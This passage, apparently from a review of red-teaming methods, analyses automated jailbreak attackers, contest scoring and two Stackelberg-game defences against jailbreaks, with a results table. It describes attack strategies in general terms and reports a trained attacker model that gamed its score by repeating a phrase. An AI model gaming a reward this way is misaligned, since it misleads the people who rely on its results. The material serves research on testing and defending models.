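Automated attackers can help fill gaps in a list of techniques. Nasr and colleagues' search tried different languages, encodings, formats and disguises without instructions to do so. However, they noticed no completely new strategy, and people in their contest succeeded in scenarios where the search failed. New techniques still appear, such as boundary point jailbreaking, but human researchers devised that one and then automated it.

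Gaps in a developer's list of harms are harder for an automated attacker to find. In all these tests, the organisers chose the harmful goal and supplied a way to score success. Such an attacker can find an unexpected way to get help with fraud, but it will not reveal that the developer left surveillance, for example, off the list. The random traffic reviews suggested earlier are more likely to reveal these gaps, because real users choose their own goals.

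### What a trained attacker is rewarded for

A developer's automated attacker pursues whatever its score rewards, so watching it may not show what real attackers want. The score may not even measure success properly. Nasr and colleagues trained attackers against two jailbreak defences using a score that combined how likely the target was to produce the harmful text with a safety classifier's rating. Against another defence, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score without showing that the defence had failed. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not exploit flaws in the scoring.

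Contest prizes have a similar effect on people. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so participants worked to shorten attacks that already succeeded, which a criminal would have no reason to do.

Even a perfect measure of whether an attack succeeds leaves out how much the operator values that success. Suppose the developer trains an attacker with equal rewards for hacking, fraud and drugs, and assumes that real attackers value them equally. If successful attacks in these families cause the developer losses of 3, 6 and 2, its best commitment is coverage of 1/3 on each. It would expect the attacker to choose drugs, for an expected loss of 1.33. If real attackers instead gain 6, 3 and 2, they will choose hacking, and the developer's expected loss will be 2. An attacker trying to do as much harm as possible would choose fraud, for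 an expected loss of 4.

An automated attacker is more useful for measuring how likely attacks are to succeed. The developer can feed the success rates into a bandit algorithm that weights successes by harm, like the one described earlier. However, these rates are probably too low. The search attack left 31% of the shared scenarios unbroken, but people broke all of them.

### Two games for language-model players

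Two recent proposals adapt Stackelberg games to players that are language models. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat a conversation as a turn-based game. The defender accepts, rejects or redirects each request, and the attacker sees the response before writing the next one. If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

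There are far too many possible conversations for the defender to solve this game by working backwards from the end of each one, so Han and Zhu explore part of the game with a search method from robot motion planning. Their defence, the Purple Agent, uses the same search to look for prompts that an attacker might try next. It stores the ones that would succeed, along with any past jailbreaks, and blocks new prompts that closely resemble them.

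The paper defines a local equilibrium as a state in which the current prompt fails and similar prompts have a low average success rate. It does not prove that the defence reaches this state. A low average is also a weak standard of safety. If five of 100 similar prompts work, the average success rate is only 5%, but an attacker who tries them all will succeed. The defender's payoff does not reward helping harmless users, so refusing every request would be an optimal strategy.

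Han and Zhu tested the defence on four models. The table shows the average number of jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V3 over five runs, using the stronger of their two search attacks.

| Rounds of search | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The defence prevented a smaller share of jailbreaks the longer the search went on. With 100 rounds on the other three models, the reduction ranged from about 20% on Llama 3.1 70B to 42% on Qwen-Plus. The search included no method for working around the blocking rule, so an attacker who had studied the rule would probably do better. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that harmless users would see little disruption, but they report no test on harmless prompts.

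Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, drops the assumption that the leader knows how the follower will respond. Each player chooses instructions for a language model, and the leader bases its choice on a conjecture about the follower's behaviour. In equilibrium, the leader's instructions are optimal given the conjecture, and the conjecture matches the follower's actual behaviour as closely as the leader's set of possible models allows. Zhu does not prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

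The paper's example is a phishing email in which the attacker is the leader and the recipient is the follower, the reverse of the roles in red-teaming. The attacker's model sends a particular message 94% of the time, and the recipient clicks on it 27% of the time, so the attack succeeds with this message about 25% of the time. Zhu assumed these numbers to show how the calculation works.

Conjectures realistically describe what a developer knows about attackers, but a conjecture can fit the evidence and still be wrong. In the earlier example of deception, the developer wrongly concluded that the game was zero-sum and chose a plan under which the attacker's later choices never contradicted that belief. The same can happen without deception if the developer starts from the wrong conjecture.

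Neither proposal divides a testing budget among attack families. The budget in Han and Zhu's experiments is the number of rounds in a single search, and Zhu's game has no budget. A developer could still use Han and Zhu's search to automate testing within one family, after deciding by some other method how much testing that family should get.
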